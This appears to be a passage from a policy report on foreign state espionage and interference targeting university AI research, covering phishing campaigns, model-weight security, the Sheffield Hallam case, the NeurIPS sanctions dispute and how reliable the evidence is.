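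A foreign intelligence service can approach a researcher at little cost by sending an invitation to speak at a conference. The bulletin lists unsolicited invitations, requests for peer review and offers of equipment as possible signs of an approach. Most invitations are genuine, and academics need them for their careers. The danger is that the hosts get several days with the researcher and perhaps access to an unattended laptop. The bulletin therefore advises travellers to remove sensitive research from their devices and to take a different phone if they can.

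### Pressure on relatives

Some researchers have parents or siblings within reach of the state that wants their information. Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told the Stanford Review that Chinese police had called in students' relatives to encourage the students to hand over information. He said the authorities offer rewards as well as punishments. States also threaten families to silence critics abroad.

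The newspaper concludes that Chinese students have no choice but to cooperate, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work. But a China expert at Stanford told the newspaper that some students resist by providing only the bare minimum, while others cooperate to keep their scholarships or to get ahead.

A background check will rarely find this kind of pressure, because it can begin after the student arrives and doesn't show up in their employment or publication history. The university is more likely to hear of it from the student, but students who expect to be treated as suspects or to lose their visas have good reason not to report it.

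### Phishing campaigns against AI experts

Phishing means tricking people into opening a harmful file or typing their password into a fake website. Criminals often send the same email to thousands of people, whereas state hackers may write to only a few.

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint found a campaign that targeted fewer than ten people. The sender pretended to be a user having problems with an AI tool and attached a file that supposedly explained them, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The file installed a program that let the attacker record keystrokes and copy files remotely. Proofpoint's *Artificial Sweetener* concludes that the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The company found traces of Chinese in the software, but it could not confidently link the campaign to a state's objectives.

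It is unclear how far this campaign involved universities. Proofpoint wrote that the targets included organisations in academia, industry and government, but also that all the recipients seemed to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation.

The campaigns that followed targeted people who advise on policy. In July and August 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 posed as the chair of the US House committee on competition with China. It wrote to government offices, think tanks and academic organisations that work on trade and relations with China (The Hacker News, 2025).

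A separate group, TA419, turned to AI policy in 2026. In February it impersonated a senior employee of Anthropic and asked a think tank analyst to comment on the military's use of the company's models. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the foreign policy expert Heidi Crebo-Rediker. According to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the July emails went to experts at universities, think tanks and law firms. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that the emails invited recipients to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed.

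*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes a first email that contained no link and asked only for a reply. Anyone who replied received a link, supposedly to further information, that led to a false Microsoft sign-in page. The attackers used this page to pass the victim's details to Microsoft's real service. The victim typed a password and completed the second security check as usual, and the attackers copied the session, the record that keeps a user signed in. A one-time code from a phone doesn't prevent this, because the victim enters the code on the false page. Passkeys and physical security keys give better protection because they work only with the genuine website's address.

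Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reported fewer than ten targets. The ChinaTechNews version names one of them, Alex Engler, who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Proofpoint did not say whether TA419 got into any accounts. It linked TA419 to China based on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, but Otto notes that Proofpoint did not directly tie the campaign to the Chinese government. China denies conducting cyber espionage.

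A policy expert's inbox may show what officials are planning on chip exports before they announce it, though it is unlikely to contain an AI model. Attackers can also use the expert's account to deceive other people, because an email from a colleague's real account is more convincing than one that only copies the colleague's name. In *Tall Tales* (2026), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined another China-linked operation that impersonated people its targets knew. Citizen Lab concluded that the group behind it probably only broke into email accounts. Such a group may leave others to exploit the accounts.

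### Passwords, shared computers and borrowed code

The largest known theft from universities relied on phishing too. In March 2018 American prosecutors charged nine hackers who worked for the Mabna Institute, which *Safeguarding Academia* describes as sponsored by the Iranian government. The hackers allegedly broke into 8,000 accounts at 144 American universities and 176 in other countries, and took 31.5 terabytes of academic data. The accounts averaged only 25 per university, few enough that each university could overlook the breach.

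A stolen password can do more damage on a shared computing cluster than in an inbox. Hundreds of people may use the same machines, log in from home or abroad, and keep data in shared storage. An intruder with one student's password looks like that student, and can search for folders that other users forgot to restrict or for keys that give access to other machines. In May 2020, several European academic supercomputers, including Britain's ARCHER in Edinburgh, shut down after intruders got in with stolen logins. Some of the intruders seem to have wanted the computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but a spy could have got in the same way.

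Researchers also run a lot of code written by strangers. A typical AI project depends on dozens of free packages, each of which depends on others, and few groups read the code in any of them. An attacker who alters one package reaches everyone who installs the new version. In December 2022, someone published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could receive a program that copied files and login keys from their machines. Nobody has publicly tied that incident to a state. The method suits espionage against AI research because so many groups use the same tools, but it also reaches thousands of machines that don't interest a spy, which makes it more likely that someone will notice.

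Insiders need none of these techniques because they already have access. They may act for money, out of loyalty to a country, or under pressure. *Safeguarding Academia* calls them one of the greatest sources of intellectual property theft in American research. The warning signs it lists include repeated security violations and attempts to get information that the person's job doesn't require. These are hard to spot in a university, where curiosity about neighbouring projects is normal and often welcome. Access records help more, since they can show that someone copied an entire dataset the week before leaving.

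### What the attack figures count

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), run by the UK government's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that 98% of higher education institutions had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43% of businesses. The figure for universities was 91% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Education Sector Faces Surge in Cyber Breaches Despite Stable National Threat Levels*. The rise means little, because the survey covered only 49 institutions in the latest year and 32 in the year before.

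The survey sorts incidents by type and doesn't show how many involved a foreign state. Most are probably ordinary crime. An institution counts as attacked if it notices a single phishing email, and 96% of the affected colleges and universities reported phishing. Among them, 49% suffered some harm to their systems, and 23% said someone had used compromised accounts or systems for illicit purposes. The figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions, and spies try harder than most criminals to stay hidden.

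More surprisingly, 29% of the affected colleges and universities reported that staff had accessed files or networks without permission, and 23% reported the same of students, compared with 17% for outsiders. Many of these incidents may be as minor as a student looking in the wrong folder, but they show that internal barriers are often weak, which would help an insider working for a state as much as an intruder with a stolen password.

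### Protecting model weights from a state

The usual measure of how well a trained model is protected comes from the American research institute RAND. In 2024 its researchers Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each named for the attackers its defences should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
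| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that RAND identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights. They include physical as well as digital theft, so a stronger firewall protects against only some of them. To reach the higher security levels, an institution has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people and programs use them, and record every access. At level 5, the model would run on an isolated network that limits how much data can leave, so that nobody could copy a very large file quickly. The institution would also have to vet its staff closely and check its hardware for tampering. Some of these measures take years because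 they affect the design of the building and the choice of chips.

University clusters are designed for easy access. Users install their own software, visitors get accounts within days, and researchers may download models to their laptops. No official body rates academic clusters on RAND's scale, but a typical one would probably reach level 1 or 2. Even the largest companies are well short of level 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

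Few universities need level 5. They publish much of what they train, and a specialised model seldom justifies a state's most expensive operation. A group that holds something sensitive, such as an unreleased tool for detecting attacks, can move it to a small separate system with a short list of users. National laboratories that do weapons work already run isolated networks. A government evaluator can reduce its risk by testing a company's model on the company's own machines, so it never holds a copy.

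None of this protects what researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, and identifies 44 ways they could leak. An institution can restrict access to weights because they are files, but a good idea for training a model may be in a chat message, a notebook and several people's heads. Someone can reveal it in a brief conversation, which is what a false recruiter hopes will happen.

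### How AI has changed the cost

A language model can read about a target, choose a believable pretext and write a convincing phishing email in fluent English within minutes, which used to take an attacker longer. It can also keep up the conversation for weeks. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, described a suspected Chinese spy who posed as a journalist and sent a link that ended in "source=chatgpt.com". The target took this as a sign that the impostor was using ChatGPT to research people.

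More convincing phishing emails fool more people. A group of schools interviewed for the British survey said it tests its staff with fake phishing emails. The share who fell for them had been falling until one very convincing message about payroll changes raised it from 5% to 17%. Attackers once had to save that kind of effort for their most valuable targets, but they can now also put it into emails to doctoral students.

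Breaking into systems has also become cheaper. Finding a weakness and working through a network used to take weeks of skilled labour, but the strongest models can now do much of it with little human help. In September 2026 Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular. China and Russia already had skilled hackers, so they benefit mainly by being able to pursue more targets at once. They may now find it worthwhile to spend a few hundred dollars on computing to attack a university that never justified a month of a specialist's time.

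Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, if they have the staff to act on the results. One British university told the survey's interviewers that its team had shrunk from five people to one and could no longer install security updates as promptly as it should. The government's Cyber Essentials scheme sets a 14-day limit for installing those updates, which may already be too slow against an attacker who uses AI to exploit a newly published flaw.

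## How do foreign states try to influence what researchers study and say?

A state that seeks influence over research tries to change people's decisions, for example by getting them to drop a project, cancel a speaker or choose a friendlier head of department. Nobody takes any files, as they would in a theft of research results, so the university's access records show nothing unusual. Often the only sign is a paper that is never published, and that can happen for many innocent reasons.

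The British guidance *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference* lists decisions that foreign interference may target, including what academics publish, whom a university appoints and which events it hosts. It also names people with influence over "technology governance" as possible targets, which describes many academics who advise officials on AI.

### What a state can offer or withhold

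A foreign government has power over a university that depends on fees from that country's students. The Chinese embassy counts more than 200,000 Chinese students in Britain, and their fees help universities that are short of money. A government can steer students away from a university by criticising it publicly or by making its website hard to reach. Managers who know this may discourage a sensitive project before any official complains. A large donor who might give again has similar power.

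Funding can also come with conditions. In 2024 the Office for Students (OfS), England's university regulator, advised universities to end overseas agreements that restrict free speech, according to Times Higher Education's *Close overseas partnerships that harm free speech, says OfS* (2024). One of its examples was a visiting scholarship programme funded by a foreign government. Such a scholarship might require its holders to follow instructions from consular staff. By January 2026 the regulator's free speech director was questioning vice-chancellors about students on Chinese government scholarships, according to Times Higher Education's *Vice-chancellors under pressure from OfS to cut China ties* (2026). The article also reported that some vice-chancellors thought the regulator was overstepping its role.

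Visas matter most to people who need to visit the country they study. In March 2021 China banned Jo Smith Finley, a Newcastle University specialist on Xinjiang, from entering the country. Younger scholars can see from such a case that they might lose access too if they study the same subject. A university with an office abroad is also vulnerable because the other state's police have power over its local employees.

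### Intimidation of students and academics

The British government uses the term transnational repression for crimes that a foreign state directs against individuals. Its guidance says that few people in the UK experience this, but that the effects can be severe. Students from the state responsible are especially exposed because they usually have family there and expect to return.

Michelle Shipworth of University College London argued in *Treat surveillance of Chinese students in UK as ‘welfare threat’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) that secret monitoring of Chinese students endangers their safety and well-being as well as free speech. A student who suspects a classmate of reporting to the Chinese authorities may keep quiet in seminars or choose a safer dissertation topic, and the lecturer may never find out why. This could affect AI research groups more than most, since many of their doctoral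 students come from China.

Academics of other nationalities also report intimidation. In New Zealand, the political scientist Anne-Marie Brady had two break-ins at her office and a burglary at home within a year, and Chinese security agents questioned her friends. Dunning (2026), in *The UK's China researchers need more courage*, reports that Brady thought she was targeted for her research on the United Front Work Department, which seeks support for the Chinese Communist Party among people of Chinese descent abroad. Her explanation of the motive does not prove who broke in. Dunning's own research group in Britain has faced attempted cyber attacks, impersonation and strange messages to relatives. Dunning accepts that some activists exaggerate Chinese interference, but criticises prominent people who dismiss incidents like Brady's as fringe cases.

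### Sheffield Hallam University

The best-documented British case concerns Laura Murphy, professor of human rights and contemporary slavery at Sheffield Hallam University. Her team traced supply chains to find goods that Uyghurs in Xinjiang may have made under forced labour, which China denies using. In November 2025, the BBC's *China intimidated UK university to ditch human rights research, documents show* and other press reports made the case public, using internal documents that Murphy had obtained from the university by legal request.

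When Murphy published a report on solar panels in 2021, the director of her research centre called it an "exceptional moment" for the centre. By August 2022, China's foreign ministry had denounced the university, and China had blocked its websites and email. Students due to start in Sheffield could not reach the enrolment site or arrange airport pickups. The university earned £3.8 million from China and Hong Kong in 2021/22, and its officials feared a boycott by applicants and recruitment agents.

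Murphy took a career break in late 2023 to work for the US government. That December, her unit published a report on clothing, and Smart Shirts, a Hong Kong supplier named in it, sued the university for libel. In April 2024, according to the university's summary of the risks, three officers of the "National Security Service" visited its office in China. They questioned a local employee for two hours about the research and made clear in a threatening tone that it should stop. On another visit, officers said the internet problems were due to the Uyghur research on the university's website. The PIE News' *UK uni maintains China research pause not tied to “commercial interests”* (2025) points out that no Chinese organisation is formally called the "National Security Service". The officers may have come from the Ministry of State Security (MSS).

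In July 2024 university officials wrote that keeping the business in China and publishing the research were "now untenable bedfellows". In August they decided to end the research despite what they called significant offers of continued funding. In September the Chinese officers learned that the university would not publish the team's final report. Relations improved immediately, according to the risk summary, and the threat to staff seemed to have gone.

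When Murphy returned in early 2025, the university told her she could not continue her research on supply chains and forced labour in China. It had also closed her unit, laid off her team and returned the research money. Her solicitors' account, Leigh Day's *Sheffield Hallam University, recognising its failure to protect academic freedom* (2025), says the ban covered supply chains in critical minerals and advanced technology. After the lawyers intervened and the documents came out, the university apologised to Murphy and said she could resume her work.

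The university denies that it acted to protect its income from China. It says the decision had a complex set of causes, including its failure to get professional indemnity insurance, and that it never "proactively made contact with Chinese security services". It also says China is not a significant market, since only 73 Chinese students enrolled in 2024/25, down from 500 in 2018. The Chinese embassy called the research centre's reports on Xinjiang fake and said some of their authors had received American government money. Murphy confirmed that she had received American and British government funding for her work on China.

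The university's insurers did stop covering defamation claims for an entire research institute, and in December 2024 the High Court found in a preliminary ruling that the clothing report was defamatory. But the university had decided not to publish the final report at least three months before that ruling, and in its July email it gave the business in China as a reason. Although the enrolment figure was low, the university believed that the internet block had hurt recruitment. Money therefore probably played some part in the decision, but the documents don't show how much it mattered compared with the lawsuit and the danger to staff.

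The government referred the case to counter-terrorism police under section 3 of the National Security Act, which covers assisting a foreign intelligence service. The referral suggests that managers who give in to a foreign service's demands could face legal risk. In December 2025 an education minister told Parliament that enquiries were still active, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sheffield Hallam University* (2025).

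The public knows about these events mainly because Murphy demanded the documents. Neil Ashdown, a research security specialist, wrote in the RUSI guest commentary *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* that it was surprising to see the case reported at all, because both universities and the government consider such incidents too sensitive to discuss.

### The MI5 briefing of February 2026

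Three months after the case became public, MI5 briefed leaders of more than 70 universities on how foreign states try to shape and censor research and teaching, and how to resist and report such attempts. The briefing also included the warning about recruitment through LinkedIn. It was the second such event and the largest so far, according to the UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*.

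The government issued its guidance for universities on the same day it announced the briefing. It also committed £3 million to measures including an Academic Interference Reporting Route, which lets senior university leaders report concerns directly to the government and the security services. By April, more than 250 higher education staff had attended follow-up workshops, according to the UK government (2026).

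Because university managers are the ones who can use the reporting route, it would help a vice-chancellor who wants to resist pressure but do less for a researcher whose own managers have given in, as Murphy's lawyers say happened at Sheffield Hallam. Staff in England gained another option on 1 September 2026, when new rules took effect for a free speech complaints scheme run by the Office for Students. They still need to know that someone has interfered, though, and Murphy needed a legal request to find out why her university had stopped her work.

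### What this means for AI

The best-known cases of foreign interference in universities concern human rights and Chinese politics. There is no widely known AI case like the one at Sheffield Hallam University, where documents show that a foreign security service pressed the university to end a project. Such incidents rarely become public, so the lack of a known AI case is weak evidence of how often they happen.

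The same methods could work on AI research. Suppose a computer science department's master's courses depend on Chinese students, and a group there tests whether Chinese language models avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. An official might be able to stop the tests without mentioning them, by making a remark to the head of department about next year's recruitment. Research on facial recognition in Xinjiang would be vulnerable to the same pressure, and Murphy now plans to study forced labour in the supply chains of emerging technology.

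States also shape AI openly. Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow the state's political line, and systems that researchers abroad build on Chinese models may inherit some of the resulting gaps. Chinese companies, including the camera maker Dahua, have proposed technical standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Companies from other countries propose standards too. These practices can affect what AI systems do around the world, but they aren't interference unless they involve deception, bribery or threats.

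### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the United States and China both affected who could take part in NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, without threatening any researcher. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California, so it must obey American sanctions wherever the meeting takes place. In earlier years it had excluded only people and organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which is often used against militants and drug traffickers.

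On 23 March the organisers published a handbook for the 2026 conference that linked to a much broader Treasury search tool, which also covers companies under narrower restrictions, such as limits on American investment. Read literally, the new rule barred papers from Huawei and from the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. Researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers for the conference, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

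The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for science and technology professionals, responded on 27 March. Its *Statement* (2026) said that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers.

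The conference reversed the policy later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. It blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. The boycott may have hastened the correction, but the organisers had reason to fix such a mistake anyway, and protests came from several countries.

CAST kept its position after the apology. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared that officials would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. CAST's formal penalty covered only its own grants and still allowed Chinese academic societies to recognise the papers' influence. The researchers seem to have gone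 further than the rule required because they could not tell how others would apply it.

CAST's boycott is probably influence rather than interference under the British definition, because the association openly announced what it would do with its own money. The pressure that individual scientists felt is harder to classify. Nobody has shown that American officials asked for the broader ban. The foundation mistakenly went further than the law required, and for four days Chinese researchers had reason to think that American sanctions had barred them from a conference in Australia.

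### Lobbying, and pressure from home

An embassy that complains openly to a university is lobbying. If an official then mentions over dinner how many students their country sends there, the vice-chancellor may take this as a threat, which the official can deny making. A third party can also deliver the message without revealing who sent it. The university may have to look at contacts over several months to judge whether it is being threatened, and different managers may each have seen only one of them.

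Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme makes some of these contacts easier to interpret, because it requires people to register political influence activities they carry out for a foreign power. As of February 2026, its stricter tier covered Russia and Iran but not China. Registration does not help with self-censorship, because a researcher who avoids a subject to protect a future visa has had no contact to register.

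China scholars also disagree about where the pressure comes from. Brown (2026), in *The UK is making it impossible to study China honestly*, argues that academics in Britain who do not treat China as an existential threat are at high risk of being attacked as "panda huggers". Dunning's article, published less than three weeks later, calls for scholars to do more research that the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. Both could be right, because the same academic can lose access to China over one paper and be accused of naivety at home over another.

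Domestic governments also steer AI research, and they usually have more money to do so. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That July the technology secretary told the Alan Turing Institute to focus on defence and national security, and warned that its long-term funding could be reviewed. In the United States, a proposed rule due to take effect in December 2026 would require research grants to "advance the President's policy priorities" and give political appointees more say over awards. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, attributes this description to the Washington Post in *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026).

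Such decisions may change what AI institutes study more than any foreign state has. But researchers can read them, argue against them publicly and vote for or against the government that made them. The American proposal drew nearly half a million public comments. Murphy, by contrast, learned what Chinese officers had demanded only after her university had closed her unit.

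## How common is this, and how good is the evidence?

Cases like Laura Murphy's show that foreign states interfere with research, but nobody has a reliable count of how often this happens, either in AI or in research as a whole. The evidence comes from intelligence services, criminal courts, publication databases and surveys of institutions. Each source measures something different, so adding their numbers together wouldn't give a reliable total.

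| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence statements | That a security service believes a threat exists, and how large it thinks the threat is | Outsiders can't check the sources or the way of counting |
| Prosecutions | That a particular person did a particular thing | Prosecutors bring only cases they can prove in public |
| Counts of publications and affiliations | How many researchers openly list ties to certain institutions | A tie is not a transfer, and covert ties don't appear |
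| Surveys of institutions | What staff have noticed and what worries them | Staff can't report what they have missed |

### Statements by intelligence services

In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that more than 2,000 of its investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal American information and technology. The FBI was opening a new case about every 12 hours, according to Wray's remarks as quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025). That would be about 730 a year. These figures cover the whole American economy, not just AI research, and an investigation starts from a suspicion that may be wrong.

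Intelligence services can intercept messages and run informants, so they learn of operations that no university would notice. But outsiders can't check how these services reach their figures, such as MI5's count of more than 100 academics who contributed to CGTRI projects, and they can't check China's denials either.

*Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 152 incidents drawn from public information. Of these, 26% date from 2000 to 2009 and 74% from 2010 to 2020. CSIS warns that the increase may partly reflect greater public attention and a US government that became more willing to name China after 2007.

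### The record of the China Initiative

The largest set of relevant prosecutions comes from the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department never clearly defined which cases belonged to it, so counts differ. MIT Technology Review built the best-known public database. By December 2021 it had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had been convicted.

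Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. The magazine classed another 23 as research integrity cases, in which prosecutors typically accused academics of hiding a Chinese job or grant from their university or an American funder. Many of the others concerned hacking or illegal exports.

There is even less evidence of spying by academics. In November 2020 the administration conceded it had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, none for economic espionage, according to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*. Rowe's *Academic Economic Espionage?* (2023) counts more than a dozen high-profile prosecutions in academia since 2019. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. A jury convicted the Kansas chemist Franklin Tao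 in 2022, but the trial judge threw out most of the verdict and an appeals court overturned the rest in 2024.

One of the few cases with a link to AI involved Turab Lookman, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who used machine learning to search for new materials. In 2020, Lookman pleaded guilty to lying about contacts with China's Thousand Talents Plan and received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. The conviction did not establish that any research had reached China.

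The Department of Justice dropped the name "China Initiative" in February 2022 and returned to the program's original emphasis on economic espionage and trade secrets, ASEE Prism (2022) reported. By then, many scientists of Chinese descent feared the program.

Critics say prosecutors went looking for spies and found paperwork errors, which is true of many of the academic cases. But the shortage of espionage convictions doesn't prove that espionage is rare. To convict someone of spying, prosecutors may have to reveal how an intelligence service learned of it, whereas they can prove a false statement with a grant form and a foreign contract. The Economic Espionage Act also fits universities badly. It protects trade secrets, which the owner must take reasonable steps to keep secret. A professor who plans to publish a method has usually taken none, so a state could obtain a lot of unpublished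 research without anyone breaking that law.

### Cases that end without a trial

Funders handle most disclosure problems themselves. The most complete record of these cases comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. The record isn't about AI, but no AI funder has published one as detailed.

The NIH received allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and June 2026 (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, 2026). It contacted the institutions of 273 of them. In 236 of those cases it found at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant, patent or talent programme award. It found no violation in 10, and some reviews are still open. More than 120 of the scientists resigned or lost their jobs. Only three, including Charles Lieber, were convicted of a crime.

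The same record can therefore be summarized as the NIH finding serious violations in 86% of the cases it pursued, or as 0.4% of the allegations leading to a conviction. The 86% is high partly because the NIH pursued the allegations that looked most promising. The conviction rate is low partly because the NIH doesn't refer every case to prosecutors. It told Congress that referral depends on the facts, the intent and the potential harm (NIH, 2025). Neither percentage measures how much research reached a foreign state, since a scientist can hide a grant without passing on anything secret.

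In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had audited 30 universities for such ties and recorded more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to Newsroom America. That is an average of fewer than three per university. These actions are not a count of losses, because a university may end a risky relationship before it causes any damage.

### Academic prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reported that lawyers and activists say the Trump administration has again stepped up its scrutiny of Chinese scientists. Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor, said at a panel in June 2026 that this amounted to a second China Initiative. He added that most of the investigations had not yet moved towards formal charges, according to Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. There is no official tally because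 there is no named programme.

The best-known academic cases of these two years concern biological material. Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the University of Michigan, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling a crop fungus and lying about it. The judge sentenced Jian to the five months already served. Prosecutors also charged several other Chinese scholars linked to Michigan, and a researcher at Indiana University over E. coli DNA. Two researchers at an NIH laboratory in Montana also face smuggling charges, according to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026). None of these cases involved AI, and most were about what someone carried through an airport or told an official about it.

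In March 2025 the FBI searched two homes of Xiaofeng Wang, a professor of cybersecurity and data privacy at Indiana University. A lawyer said soon afterwards that neither Wang nor Wang's wife faced charges. Counts of prosecutions leave out investigations that have not led to charges.

In the clearest AI conviction, which concerns a company, a San Francisco jury found the former Google engineer Ding Linwei guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges in another commercial case, over servers allegedly diverted to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

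Theft from companies may be easier to prosecute, because companies mark their secrets, restrict access to them and record who copied what. The lack of convictions for stealing AI research from universities could mean that such theft is rare, or that universities keep too little evidence to prove it.

Courts outside the United States have convicted academics in other fields of spying. In June 2024 an Estonian court sentenced Viacheslav Morozov, a political scientist at the University of Tartu, to more than six years in prison for working with Russian military intelligence.

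### The Digital Science study of October 2026

Counts of publications don't depend on anyone being caught. In the broadest count so far, Xueying Han, head of research analytics at the research technology company Digital Science, examined more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 whose authors acknowledged US federal funding. About 1.9 million researchers listed an American affiliation on these papers.

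Han compared the affiliations in the company's Dimensions database with restricted-entity lists published by the United States and allied governments, which name organisations with which dealings are banned, require a licence or are treated as high risk. In outline, this kind of matching groups papers by author, identifies the institutions each author gave on them, and checks those institutions against the lists. For example, an engineer might publish from Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the US Entity List, and then take an 18-month post in Texas. The engineer would have a link to both a restricted entity and a US institution.

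Of the researchers with both links, 48.2% (14,549 people) had held the American affiliation for 24 months or less. Han worries that they may escape the disclosure rules, because their official affiliation during the visit is usually the American host and perhaps nobody asks about the previous one.

The 14,549 short-term cases are only about 0.77% of the 1.9 million researchers. If they are 48.2% of everyone with both links, the whole group is about 30,200 people, or 1.6%. Digital Science reports that 2% of researchers held both kinds of affiliation in the same year, which may be the 1.6% rounded up. At these rates, an average university with 5,000 researchers would have had about 80 people with both links over the decade, 38 of them short-term. The study covers every field, so the share in AI could be higher or lower.

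The share of papers with a restricted-entity affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025. Tighter rules may have caused some of that fall, but the pandemic could have too. Some researchers may also have kept collaborating but left the restricted entity off their papers.

A link of this kind does not prove that anyone transferred research. The engineer in Texas might go home with unpublished code, or might stay in America permanently and bring know-how from Beihang, and the affiliations would look much the same in either case. Many restricted universities are also large, and a medical researcher at one may never meet anyone who works on weapons.

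Matching can create false links, because thousands of Chinese scientists share the same name in Latin letters and a database may merge two of them. It will also miss a restricted employer that an author doesn't mention, and someone with something to hide would leave it out. The length of a stay is also uncertain when it is estimated from the dates of papers, because a researcher who spent five years in America but published there only once could look like a short-term visitor.

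Digital Science also sells the database. *Digital Science upgrades Dimensions Research Security to a complete, audit-ready solution* (Ellis, 2026) advertises a product that helps universities, funders and government agencies find undisclosed affiliations and links to restricted entities. The study recommends that institutions screen all researchers consistently and monitor them actively, which would be good for the company's sales. But the company also reported that exposure is modest and falling, and Han argued against broader limits on collaboration, so the study was probably not meant only to frighten customers.

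### How the definition changes the count

Earlier counts were larger and more worrying. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security* cites a 2024 congressional investigation that found more than 8,800 papers with both Pentagon funding and co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of them, almost a quarter, had a co-author from what the investigators called China's "defense research and industrial base".

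In the House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach*, that phrase includes the armed forces, state weapons companies, the police, and any university that China's defence science agency helps to administer. A mathematician at a large general university of this kind counts the same as a missile designer. The definition has some basis because the agency's role gives the military a way into the university, but it is based on possible access rather than actual military work.

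*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (2026), by the American research security group CRSI, looks more narrowly at collaboration between federally funded researchers and Chinese defence laboratories. CRSI states that naming a person or institution doesn't imply any violation of the law. The study also relies on the Dimensions database, so it and the Digital Science study would share any mistakes in the data and can't fully confirm each other. Papers also appear a year or more after the work, and an author may have changed jobs in between, so publications are a poor test of recent policies.

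### Surveys of institutions

Most surveys do not measure how often foreign states target research institutions. The British survey of cyber security breaches counts attacks but does not identify which came from a state. The University of Manchester study by James and colleagues examined how people in European research perceive the threats. A Digital Science survey of 380 academics and university staff from 70 countries provides evidence of workload and worry rather than espionage. In it, 58% expected to spend more time on research security in five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* (2024).

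Michael Shannon, a former government investigator now at the risk assessment company IPTalons, told Physics Today that 95% of US-funded researchers have international connections, that 75–80% of those researchers have failed to report something, and that 3–5% of the omissions are deliberate (*US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*). If each researcher with an omission left out one thing, 2–4% of all US-funded researchers would have hidden something on purpose. These estimates come from the data of a company that sells checks on researchers, and the researchers it examines may not be typical.

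### Reasons to think the numbers are too low or too high

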